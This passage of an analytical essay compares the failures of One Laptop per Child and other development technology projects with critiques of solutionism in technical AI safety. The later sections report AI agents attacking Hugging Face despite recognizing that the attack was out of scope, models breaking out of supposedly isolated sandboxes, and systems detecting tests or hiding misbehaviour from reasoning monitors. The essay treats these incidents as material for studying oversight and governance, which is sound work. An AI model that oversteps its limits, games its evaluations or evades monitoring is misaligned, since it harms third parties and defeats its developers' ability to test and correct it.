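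| Type of project | Share that achieved its objectives |
|---|---|
| IFC investments in telecoms companies | About 75% |
| Reform of telecoms regulation and markets | 60% |
| Technology components meant to improve government or public services | Nearly 60%, including those still expected to succeed |
| Direct efforts to bring access to poor or underserved people | 30% |
| IFC investments in information technology companies | About 25% |

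The 30 percent figure is the most comparable to OLPC, since those projects also tried to reach people the market had left out. But they usually struggled because they started slowly and private phone companies reached those people first. In Bangladesh, mobile subscriptions rose from less than 1 percent of the population to 46 percent by 2010, and the Bank cancelled its plan for universal access because the country no longer seemed to need it. A cancelled plan looks like a failure in the table, even though the people it was meant for were getting phones.

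Technology inside government projects failed in more familiar ways. Almost half of the projects the evaluators assessed had design weaknesses. Some were too complicated, some had little government commitment, and some had no plan for changes in how staff would work. The evaluators also complained that projects were driven by what suppliers offered rather than what the country needed, which is close to the charge of solutionism. In more than 70 percent of the projects meant to improve how governments work, the technology component ran far behind schedule, or the Bank altered or cancelled it.

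LIRNEasia (2012), a telecoms policy research organization, objected to a simplified account of the results, which claimed that 80 percent of the Bank's technology projects had failed. It pointed out that the targeted efforts had done poorly but general reforms had done well, and that the claim made sense only if most of the money had gone to the targeted efforts.

David McKenzie, a World Bank economist, argued on the Bank's own blog that the evaluators had mostly checked whether projects met the objectives in their loan documents and had rarely considered what would have happened without the projects. In Armenia, for example, the evaluators credited Bank-supported reforms with raising mobile use from 10 percent in 2005 to 85 percent in 2009. Mobile phones were spreading quickly almost everywhere in those years, so some of that rise would surely have happened anyway. The evaluators did report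 that phones spread faster in countries the Bank had helped, but McKenzie objected that they described this analysis only in a footnote, showed no table of results and did not discuss why some countries had worked with the Bank and others had not.

His criticism applies to both the low and the high figures. A project can miss an overambitious target and still do a lot of good, and a manager who wants a good rating can set an easy target. The percentages therefore show how often projects met their targets, which is only rough evidence of benefit.

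A low success rate may not be a bad result. Three-quarters of the IFC's investments in information technology companies missed their objectives, but its returns on the whole group were positive and in line with those of other venture capital investors. It had backed a company often described as Russia's Google, and one such success can pay for many failures. This defence doesn't apply to OLPC, because Negroponte asked ministries for a million laptops at a time instead of running many small experiments and expanding the one that worked.

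The evaluators recommended that future projects take account of local conditions, training and the country's readiness. The World Bank's managers agreed but set themselves a modest target. They planned to try out studies of local conditions in two countries by the 2014 financial year, according to a page on the follow-up from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group.

Later reviews give no new success rates to compare with those of 2011. A 2021 review assessed how well prepared the World Bank was for new technologies. *Universal Digital Inclusion and Usage* (2022), a plan by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group for a further evaluation, is more useful because it gives figures on access and use. In Asia and the Pacific, fast mobile internet was available to 94 percent of people, but only 56 percent used it. The plan attributes such gaps to price, lack of skills and lack of suitable content.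 By then the Bank was judging access by whether people used a connection, a harder test than whether they had one.

### M-Pesa and the need its users found

M-Pesa is the usual example of a digital project that worked. Safaricom, a phone company, launched the service in Kenya in 2007 to let people send money by mobile phone. A customer gives cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits it to the customer's phone account. The customer then sends the money by text message, and the recipient collects the cash from another agent. More than 30 million people now use it.

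Suri and Jack (2016), in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of poverty. They compared households in places where the number of nearby agents had grown a lot with households in places where it had grown less. Safaricom did not choose those places at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Peruvian trials, though still far better than a count of customers.

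M-Pesa is an awkward case for OLPC's critics because it did not begin with a careful study of what Kenyans needed. Hughes and Lonie (2007), who led its development, explain in *M-PESA* that they designed it for people repaying small loans. They tried it out with a few hundred borrowers, who started using it to send money to one another. Safaricom then dropped the loans and sold the service as a way to send money home. The project had started with the wrong problem, and its developers found a better one from users during a pilot, a step Negroponte thought ridiculous.

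M-Pesa's success also depended on conditions already present in Kenya. Many Kenyans had phones, and shopkeepers could act as agents. People working in the city were already sending cash to their families by slower and riskier means. The government had allowed competition in telecoms, and customers trusted Safaricom with their money. Where such conditions were missing, similar services did worse. By 2011 the IFC's projects in mobile banking and mobile health had fallen short of their objectives. The evaluators mentioned uncertain regulation, weak partner banks and competition, among other risks.

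Technology alone therefore does not explain M-Pesa's success, but it contributed more than a laptop does in a school, because money that arrives on a phone is useful at once, whereas a laptop helps a pupil only if she learns something from it. M-Pesa's customers could also judge the service and stop paying if it was bad. OLPC's customers were ministers, who did not have to use the XO, and the children who used it had not chosen to buy it.

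### Tablets in Malawi

The tablet lessons in Malawi are a closer comparison, because they also had young children use devices at school. *Development of Early Mathematical Skills with a Tablet Intervention* (Pitchford, 2015) reports a randomized trial with 318 pupils in the first three grades of one urban primary school. One group used tablets with maths software, another used tablets without it, and a third had ordinary lessons. Class teachers ran the tablet sessions for about half an hour a day over eight weeks, and a volunteer organization provided technical support.

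In the second and third grades, pupils with the maths software learned more maths than both of the other groups. The third-graders' gains also showed up in a test on paper, so these pupils had not merely become good at using the tablet. First-graders with the software had no such advantage.

This trial is unusually informative because one group had tablets but no maths software. If children learned more simply because tablets are exciting, that group should have gained too. The Peruvian trials had no such group.

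However, the trial was short and took place in a single school that had technical help. It does not show whether the gains would last for years, or whether village schools could keep the tablets charged and working. The need was clear, since Malawi's early grades have very large classes and many pupils fall behind in arithmetic. Some of the necessary institutional support was already in place, and the rest was brought in for the trial. A government that extended such lessons to thousands of schools would have to provide the rest itself, which Uruguay and Paraguay Educa both struggled to do.

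Heeks's few successes in government had similar advantages. For South Africa's 1999 election, officials used a bar-code system to register 18.4 million voters in nine days. They had a deadline, an electoral commission in charge and a clear need after the difficulties of 1994. The programme also trained 300,000 people, a scale of training that no seller of cheap laptops had suggested. This account comes from Microsoft, so it probably leaves out whatever went wrong.

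### What a fair comparison would need

All these cases are weaker as evidence because somebody chose them for being interesting. A laptop that a Secretary-General breaks on stage makes a better story than a shipment of textbooks that nobody opens, so journalists may report digital failures more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 digital projects and 1,000 other projects each fail 40 percent of the time. If journalists write about one in ten of the digital failures but only one in fifty of the others, readers will hear of 40 failed digital projects and 8 failed projects of other kinds. They will conclude that technology is the problem, although both kinds fail equally often.

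Projects without computers often fail too, as the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel's low ratings for textbooks and school buildings suggest. Computer projects also fail often in rich countries. The Bank's evaluators compared its technology components with other public and private technology projects and found similarly high failure rates. This suggests that some of the trouble comes from computer projects in general, not from conditions peculiar to poor countries. The comparison does not show whether a ministry would have done better with a project that used no computers.

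To find out whether digital projects fail more often than others, researchers would need a list of every project made when funders approved it, so that forgotten projects are included. They would match digital projects with non-digital ones of similar size and ambition in the same country and sector, and judge both by standards fixed beforehand. They would need about 385 projects of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 40 and 50 percent, so Heeks's 11 projects were too few.

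The World Bank's records might cover enough projects to compare those with technology to those without. Between 2003 and 2010, the Bank approved 1,300 projects that included technology, 74 percent of the total, which leaves roughly 450 that did not. But a road project that buys a few office computers is not really a digital project. It would be better to compare parts of the same project, such as a health programme's new record system and its new clinics. The same ministry would be responsible for both, so neither a weak government nor a poor country could explain why one part did worse.

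It is harder to establish whether digital projects fail for different reasons than other development projects do, because researchers also have to look for those reasons in successful projects. If 80 percent of failed projects had no repair budget but 80 percent of successful ones had none either, the missing budget would not explain the failures. With records of both, researchers could check whether digital projects are more likely to lack a study of need or someone to maintain the equipment, and whether that lack does more damage when the equipment is a computer than when it is a water pump.

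## Whether the lesson applies to technical AI safety

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended. Some researchers train systems to act on people's intentions or values, which they call alignment. Others test systems for dangerous behaviour or study what happens inside them. Critics have accused the field of solutionism, as others accused OLPC, which raises the question of whether the laptop's failure is a warning for AI safety too.

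### The argument from the laptop

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. OLPC failed at its goal.
2. It failed because a technical product stood in for social and institutional work.
3. Technical AI safety programmes make the same substitution.
4. So they are liable to fail in the same way.

The evidence for the first premise is strong if the goal was better schoolwork. In the ten-year Peruvian trial, Cueto and colleagues could rule out all but tiny gains in second-graders' test scores. The evidence is weaker if the goal was Papert's, learning how to learn, because nobody tested that properly. The best evidence also comes from only one country, while OLPC operated in more than 40, according to the researchers' VoxDev summary, *One Laptop Per Child*.

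The evidence for the second premise is only moderate. The programmes that paid for what OLPC had left out did better, and Cueto and colleagues think their survey suggests that teachers needed more support. But no trial compared XOs with and without that support. The success of maths software in El Salvador also suggests that the XO may have lacked good teaching software as much as good institutions, and the lack of software would be a technical problem that technical work could fix.

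The laptops provide no evidence at all for the third premise, which depends on what people in AI safety actually do.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if technical products usually fail when they stand in for social work. Iodized salt is one that succeeds, and the VoxDev summary lists studies of educational technology that found positive, null and negative effects. OLPC therefore gives us at most a reason to look for the same mistake in AI safety, and we can't infer from it how likely the field is to fail.

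### The solutionism trap

The best-known account of solutionism in machine learning concerns fairness, not safety. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps for researchers who try to make software treat people fairly. One of them, the solutionism trap, is the failure to recognize that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. A researcher who starts with software can keep adding parts of its social setting to the model, but never reaches the question of whether to build the software at all.

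Selbst and colleagues give the example of software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing. Its designers may guarantee that the scores meet some measure of fairness. But a judge decides who goes free, and if she follows the scores only some of the time, the guarantee does not cover her decisions. They also cite a case from development work, in which French engineers designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, partly because nobody had considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for metered electricity.

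They think that starting from technology is wrong when the meaning of the goal is disputed or keeps changing, or when the situation is too complex to model. They also warn against redefining a problem to fit the solution at hand, for example by treating fairness as whatever a formula can measure.

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) apply the five traps to AI safety in *AI Development for the Public Interest*. They credit safety researchers with asking whether a system has the right objective, while most engineers ask only how well it pursues its existing objective. But they find that safety researchers answer largely with formal methods borrowed from economics, and think hard about society mainly when humanity's survival is at stake.

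The best recent evidence for the third premise is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person picks. Preferences and values can differ, since someone may pick the more flattering answer and still value honesty. If researchers treat preferences as values because a computer can learn preferences, they are redefining the problem in the way Selbst and colleagues describe.

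However, the sample may make the field look more technical than it is. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training AI systems and looked at work up to 2024 that cited them, favouring papers with many citations, so papers on law or institutions were less likely to turn up. Also, a researcher who does not define values has not necessarily replaced anyone's institutional work. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) reports that the debate on AI safety has already shifted towards institutions, law and the distribution of power. Both accounts could be right, because the people who write about governance are mostly not the people who train models.

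### Casper and Pi on institutions

Stephen Casper, a technical AI researcher, made a more direct case in 2025. He takes alignment to mean getting AI systems to serve the goals of the people who operate them. He argues that this would be enough for safety only under two conditions, both of which he doubts: that the combined effects of AI on society could not cause a catastrophe, and that the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible.

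Casper's best example is nuclear technology. Reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when their operators want them to, so engineers have almost solved the "alignment" of nuclear technology, but the world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. Casper concludes that safety is a permanent task, like politics, and that people who care about it should put more effort into government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters. He also thinks better alignment can do harm by speeding up AI development and making misuse more effective.

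Toyama's amplification thesis fits this argument better than it fits the XO. An AI system that does exactly what its operator wants magnifies human intent almost by definition, whether that intent is good or bad. The thesis does not fit a system that does something nobody intended, which is the danger that worries alignment researchers most.

In the short commentary *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Pi (2025) objects that the field treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable. AGI means AI that could outdo people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If researchers assume it is coming, they can only ask how to make it safe, and nobody asks whether people want it. Pi disputes the assumption, noting that societies have limited research into nuclear weapons and human embryos. She adds that companies building AGI fund much of the research on its safety, which may influence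 the questions researchers ask, and that governments discuss the subject at meetings of invited experts.

In a review of the commentary, Elsner (2025) found the point about funding the most interesting, but wondered whether the missing research already exists under another name. Many people who think that companies should not build these systems also avoid the term "AI", so nobody would file their work under AI safety. This matters for the third premise because, if others are doing the social and institutional research, technical work has not replaced it, although decision-makers may still be ignoring it.

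### Großmann on solving alignment

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the most sweeping case. He argues that alignment has no fixed goal because people disagree about values and change their minds, sometimes because of AI itself. Computer scientists have proved that, even with a fixed goal, no general procedure can certify that every sufficiently complex system will meet it. Rare failures also add up. In a made-up example, a system that handles 100 million requests a day and fails once per million would fail 100 times a day.

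Großmann's last argument is that well-behaved systems can still cause harm. A group of hackers might give up on a target because it runs unfamiliar software. An AI system could make the break-in possible by explaining the software, interpreting logs and adapting code, each of which is acceptable on its own. Systems can also behave worse together than alone. In one study he cites, organizations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics, although the models' developer had trained them to follow a written set of principles.

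The word "solvable" in Großmann's title overstates what he shows. His proofs rule out a universal guarantee, which engineers rarely have for anything complicated. He accepts that developers can meet narrow objectives under restricted conditions and that many uses do not require perfection. His argument that alignment is insufficient is stronger, because it would hold even if every system did what its operator asked.

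He is less convincing about who expects alignment to solve everything. He quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. The institute may expect a permanent solution, but it is an odd example of solutionism because stopping AI development would take an enormous political effort.

### Whether researchers think alignment is enough

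Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied to Casper that researchers in the field rarely think their work is enough. He pointed out that they often discuss governance and the race between companies, and that several organizations known for technical work had moved into policy. Casper answered that large parts of the community act as though the technical work were enough. Byrnes called this circular, because if the community means the people who do technical research, its members will naturally spend their time on it.

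Byrnes is right that researchers can work full time on the technical part of a problem without denying that the institutional part matters. But their saying that it matters is not strong evidence against the charge of solutionism. OLPC also said that teacher training must continue, then left it to ministries that often could not provide it. A better test is whether somebody is doing the institutional work and has the money for it.

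*Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk by a technical safety researcher, gives each of them some support. The speaker tells colleagues that safety "is not purely a technical problem", as Byrnes would expect. He also complains that almost all the technical work people usually discuss is of one kind, and says much more technical work should support governance.

Casper and Byrnes disagree more deeply about how hard alignment is. Casper thought it more likely than not that existing methods were already good enough for safety. Byrnes expects future systems to be far harder to align. He thinks humanity must either never build AI far more capable than people, or both invent adequate precautions and make sure everyone follows them. He compares alignment to the strictest precautions in virus laboratories, which were worth inventing even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without them. Later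 events count against Casper's view. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the evaluation organization METR called the attack a misalignment incident.

Another of Casper's critics argued that AI much smarter than people will make today's institutional problems obsolete, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. This reply helps Casper's case more than it hurts it, because treating quarrels over power and money as a shortage of intelligence is close to solutionism. Negroponte similarly hoped that a laptop would get children around weak schools.

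### Faulty machines and poor schools

Misbehaviour by an AI system is partly an engineering fault, but poor schooling is not, and a child can own a perfect laptop and still be unable to read. If an AI system deletes files that a user told it to leave alone, an engineer can look for the cause in the system and check whether a repair worked.

Some problems suit a technical fix better than others. *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008) summarizes a *Nature* article by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson on what policymakers should expect from such fixes. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes their contrast between vaccines, which have brought great progress against disease, and the teaching of reading, for which no comparably effective technology exists. A reliable way to keep AI systems within their instructions would be more like a vaccine,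 since a developer could build it into every copy. Somebody would still have to make developers use it, just as vaccines need clinics and willing patients.

The two problems also have different origins. Children were leaving school unable to read long before anyone offered them laptops, whereas AI companies make the systems whose behaviour safety researchers try to correct. Much safety research is therefore more like repairing the XO's keyboard than handing out XOs. Pi could answer that companies could choose not to build the systems. That is a fair question about AI but a weak objection to safety research, because a society that rejects AGI will still want its other AI systems to behave well.

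This reply applies to only part of the field, though. An engineer can test whether a system deleted a forbidden file, but not how frank it should be with a dying patient whose family wants the news kept from him. People disagree about such questions, and Selbst and colleagues think it is wrong to start from technology in such cases. The comparison with OLPC therefore becomes stronger as researchers move from making systems follow instructions to giving them human values.

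Necessary work is not solutionist just because it is incomplete. A seat belt is useful even on a road that also needs a speed limit. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a technical paper on AI models that give overly similar answers, acknowledges that its own proposal risks the solutionism trap, but defends technical solutions as "one lever among many". That defence is reasonable as long as somebody is also working on the non-technical measures.

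### Useless, insufficient or in the way

People who call technical safety work solutionist may mean that it is useless, that it is insufficient, or that it displaces other work. A small calculation separates these claims. Suppose that a good outcome requires both AI systems that behave as intended and institutions that control how people use them. If the two are independent, then:

*chance of a good outcome = T × I*

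*T* is the chance that the systems behave, and *I* is the chance that the institutions work. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | *T* | *I* | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Better technical work, same institutions | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Perfect technical work, same institutions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Better technical work, weaker institutions | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

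If technical work were useless, the chance of avoiding disaster would stay at 0.25. If it is useful but insufficient, it raises that chance, but only to 0.5 even when the work is perfect. If it draws effort away from institutions, the outcome can be worse than if nobody had done the extra technical work.

The laptop case cannot show that technical safety work is useless, because it concerned one product and computers did help pupils in other projects. Few of the critics make this claim. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues against aligning AI with a fixed set of values, still accepts current training methods as "safety measures for tool systems". Selbst and colleagues call most individual papers on fairness excellent on their own terms, and Großmann wants alignment research to complement political and institutional work.

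OLPC most strongly supports the claim that alignment is insufficient, because the laptop worked fairly well yet did not achieve the social result its makers wanted. But Byrnes and many of his colleagues already accept that claim, so they learn little from the example. Casper's example of nuclear weapons is also closer to the subject.

The important dispute is about whether technical fixes displace other work, and the laptop case only partly supports the claim that they do. Laptops competed with teachers and textbooks for education budgets, but nobody seems to have traced what governments gave up to buy them.

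AI safety has no single budget of this kind. If an AI company cut its spending on alignment, the money would not go to a regulator. But some people could do either kind of work, and a foundation that funds both has to choose between them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI and the environment, warns that faith in technology can divert investment, research and policy attention from other solutions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a similar "distraction argument" that worry about human extinction takes money and talent away from addressing harms that AI is already causing.

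Roytburg and Miller also examined 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. About 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, which shows that the two groups seldom work together but not that one has displaced the other. The two produced about the same number of papers, so safety research had not crowded ethics out of these conferences, though ethics might have grown faster without it. The study leaves out law and policy journals, where much of the institutional work would appear.

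Displacement can happen without competition for money. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to alignment may delay measures that are needed now. For example, a government might put off a law because companies promise that a technical answer is coming. Researchers could look for this by examining bills that legislators postponed and the reasons they gave, which would be much better evidence than any comparison with One Laptop per Child.

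### Rules that nobody can check

People can also make the opposite mistake and expect rules to work without the technical means to check whether anyone obeys them. Just as a speed limit depends on speedometers and radar, a law against releasing AI systems that help people make weapons depends on a test for whether a system does so.

Andrus and colleagues give the example of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which allows companies to process personal data if people consent. The law left the meaning of consent so vague that large companies could promote their own standards before the law caught up. More precise drafting would have solved some of this, so missing technical means were only part of the problem. They argue more generally that the law can't enforce a standard unless recognized experts can say what meeting it involves. Roytburg and Miller report a similar complaint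 from engineers, who find that calls for justice or inclusivity often give them nothing specific to build or measure.

AI systems are unusually difficult to check because they may behave differently during a test. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when AI agents knew that someone was observing them. In another study, models refused harmful requests more often on safety tests after researchers trained them on texts describing how safety evaluations work. A company could therefore pass a legally required test with a system that behaves worse in ordinary use. Lawmakers can't prevent this by wording the requirement more carefully. It takes technical safety work to design a test that the system cannot tell apart from ordinary use.

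## Which failure mechanisms can be found in AI safety programmes

Even a reader who doubts that laptops have much to do with AI can check whether AI safety programmes share the causes of OLPC's failure. Four are worth checking: the planners ignored the conditions in which children would use the laptops, the institutions needed to support the laptops were often missing, the project's goals shifted, and its founder treated urgency as a reason not to test. Recent evidence is plentiful because AI companies publicly revised their safety policies, reported accidents and paused training in 2025 and 2026. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival system Claude, so it may not be representative of companies that publish less.

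### Ignored context

OLPC sent laptops to schools that often could not charge or repair them. An AI safety programme would make the same mistake if it trusted a test result from a setting that differs from ordinary use in a way that changes the outcome.

An AI system may, for instance, recognize a test and behave better during it. A simple formula gives the size of the error:

*measured rate = (1 − r) × b*

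Here *b* is how often the system misbehaves in ordinary use, and *r* is the share of test tasks that it recognizes as tests. The formula assumes that the system behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. In a hypothetical case, if a system misbehaves in 4 percent of ordinary tasks and recognizes three-quarters of the test tasks, testers would measure a rate of 1 percent. A hundred times as many tests would make that figure more precise, but it would still be about 1 percent. To correct it, testers would have to know *r*, and a system can recognize a test without leaving any sign that it has.

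Published work shows that the problem is real but not how large it is. In the study Großmann cites, models scored better on safety tests after learning how such tests work. But the researchers had taught them this on purpose, so the study doesn't show how inflated the scores of released models are.

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search it for signs that the system suspects a test. This helps, but training can easily make the check unreliable. Großmann cites evidence that a system trained to satisfy a monitor that reads its reasoning may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

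Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In it, Anthropic says it expects to keep showing that its systems will not sabotage important work, but it does not guarantee this, because the systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. A system that recognizes a test should usually look safer than it is, so a bad result is more reliable than a good one.

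Designers can also be wrong about their test setting. Developers run risky tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that is meant to be cut off from other systems. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported cases since July 2026 in which models under test did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Some models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without serious consequences. In some of these cases, the developers had wrongly believed that the test environment was isolated.

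This closely resembles what went wrong with the laptops. In both cases, people built on an assumption about the surroundings, such as a power socket in every classroom or a sealed sandbox, without checking it well enough. But a leaky sandbox is only part of the explanation. According to Großmann's account of METR's investigation, some agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, recognized that the attack was "outside intended scope" and carried on. Better isolation would have prevented the harm to Hugging Face, but the agents would still have been willing to cause it.

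The companies have since started to check their assumptions. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Anthropic has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers and dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That number is hard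 to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

OpenAI's statement is reassuring about its monitors, but a pilot review earlier in 2026 found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. METR conducted the review with Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations had not verified the repairs.

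AI developers overlooked the conditions of their own tests, and in the worst cases they learned of the mistake through an accident. They then looked for more such mistakes and published some of their findings, whereas Negroponte hardly changed his mind for years.

### Missing institutions

OLPC expected ministries to look after the laptops, whether or not they had technicians or a repair budget. Likewise, an AI safety programme lacks an institution it needs if a test shows that a system is dangerous and nobody outside the company has the power, the information and the staff to do anything about it.

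American AI safety arrangements are mostly voluntary. In September 2026 several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. A company that breaks it will not be fined, though it may be embarrassed.

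A voluntary agreement can still change what companies do. On November 16 OpenAI signed contracts with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave the models any incentive to work against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good questions, and no outsider could answer them without access to the company's records.

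Apollo can publish findings unfavourable to OpenAI, within limits. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi welcomes the contracts but notes that they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under the published terms, no assessor can stop a release.

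Outsiders have even less influence over Anthropic's main safety documents. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research institute, Williams and Freund mainly criticise these reports because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. An independent reviewer is involved only if a model could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams and Anthropic has cut a lot from the report. The reviewer can publish objections but can't prevent anything. Anthropic says that no well-established organizations exist to do more. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help to create them by promising to use them, much as Bender thought a laptop programme could help to build the institutions it needed.

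Pi doubts that the existing evaluators are independent enough. She writes that many of them share funders with policy groups that recommend evaluation as the main way to govern AI. This overlap is a reason to look for other funders, but it does not show that any evaluator has softened a finding.

The European Union has gone much further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are the clearest evidence against the charge that institutions are missing. But OLPC's ministries were also responsible on paper, and it is less clear whether the Commission will have enough skilled staff to judge a developer's test results, or will be willing to withdraw a popular product because of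 them. The first real evidence that oversight works in practice will come when a regulator orders a developer to change or withdraw a model because of a safety test result.

The US states of California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). These laws make it harder for a company to hide its rules, but the company still writes them. Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028, and company policies can change before then. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had replaced it by July 8. An auditor in 2028 will have to establish which version applied when a model came out.

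Some of the companies agree that this is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can be used to build better ones, and control over the general pace of development. According to UA.News's summary, government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Amodei's company might gain from rules that also slowed its competitors, so his support does not prove that the rules are good. But his proposal does suggest that no American regulator has this power yet.

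### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Negroponte promised to change how children learn, but four years later the best evidence he had was school attendance. An AI company would do something similar if it replaced a safety goal it might miss with one it was likely to meet.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its scaling policy is the best-known candidate. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards make the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 no longer contains that promise. It lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors separately from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter measures, including protecting its models from theft by the most capable states, have moved to the second list.

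Anthropic gives three main reasons:

- The thresholds were too vague. Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act when models reached dangerous levels of ability, and they moved slowly.
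- One company could not meet the highest standards alone. It cites a report by the research organization RAND that calls the strictest level of security for models "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher standards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it says it rejected this option because a loose definition would have defeated the purpose of the policy. That counts in its favour, since quietly weakening a definition is much harder for outsiders to notice than openly dropping a promise.

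Version 3.0 also argues more generally that if a careful company stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how others would react if a careful company stopped building AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first dangerously capable system, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 4 percent if the careful company is first and 20 percent if the careless one is. The overall chance is then 12 percent. If the careful company stops, the careless one will certainly be first and the chance rises to 20 percent, which is what worries Anthropic. But if the careful company's decision alarms governments into passing rules that cut the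 careless company's risk to 10 percent, the overall chance is slightly lower than if the careful company had continued.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how other people would react. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments and other companies to act, but they doubt that Anthropic would ever have kept its promise. They also found that the promise had always been weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people had still taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

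Williams and Freund defend the revision on other grounds. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. The new policy removes much of that incentive. Anthropic has kept all its existing safeguards and still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make a good case for the safety of its models. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep.

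Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also redefined its threshold for AI research. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model reached it. The new threshold, which Anthropic had previously used to define a higher level, is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Raising a threshold delays any duties attached to it, and competition between companies does not make the old threshold harder to measure.

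Anthropic's policy change gets a mixed result on the three questions that separate a revised goal from a retreat. Anthropic made the change before it reached the higher levels, so it had not yet broken the old promise, but it already suspected that it could not keep it. The new goals are specific enough that the company could miss them. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe had no say in any version of the policy.

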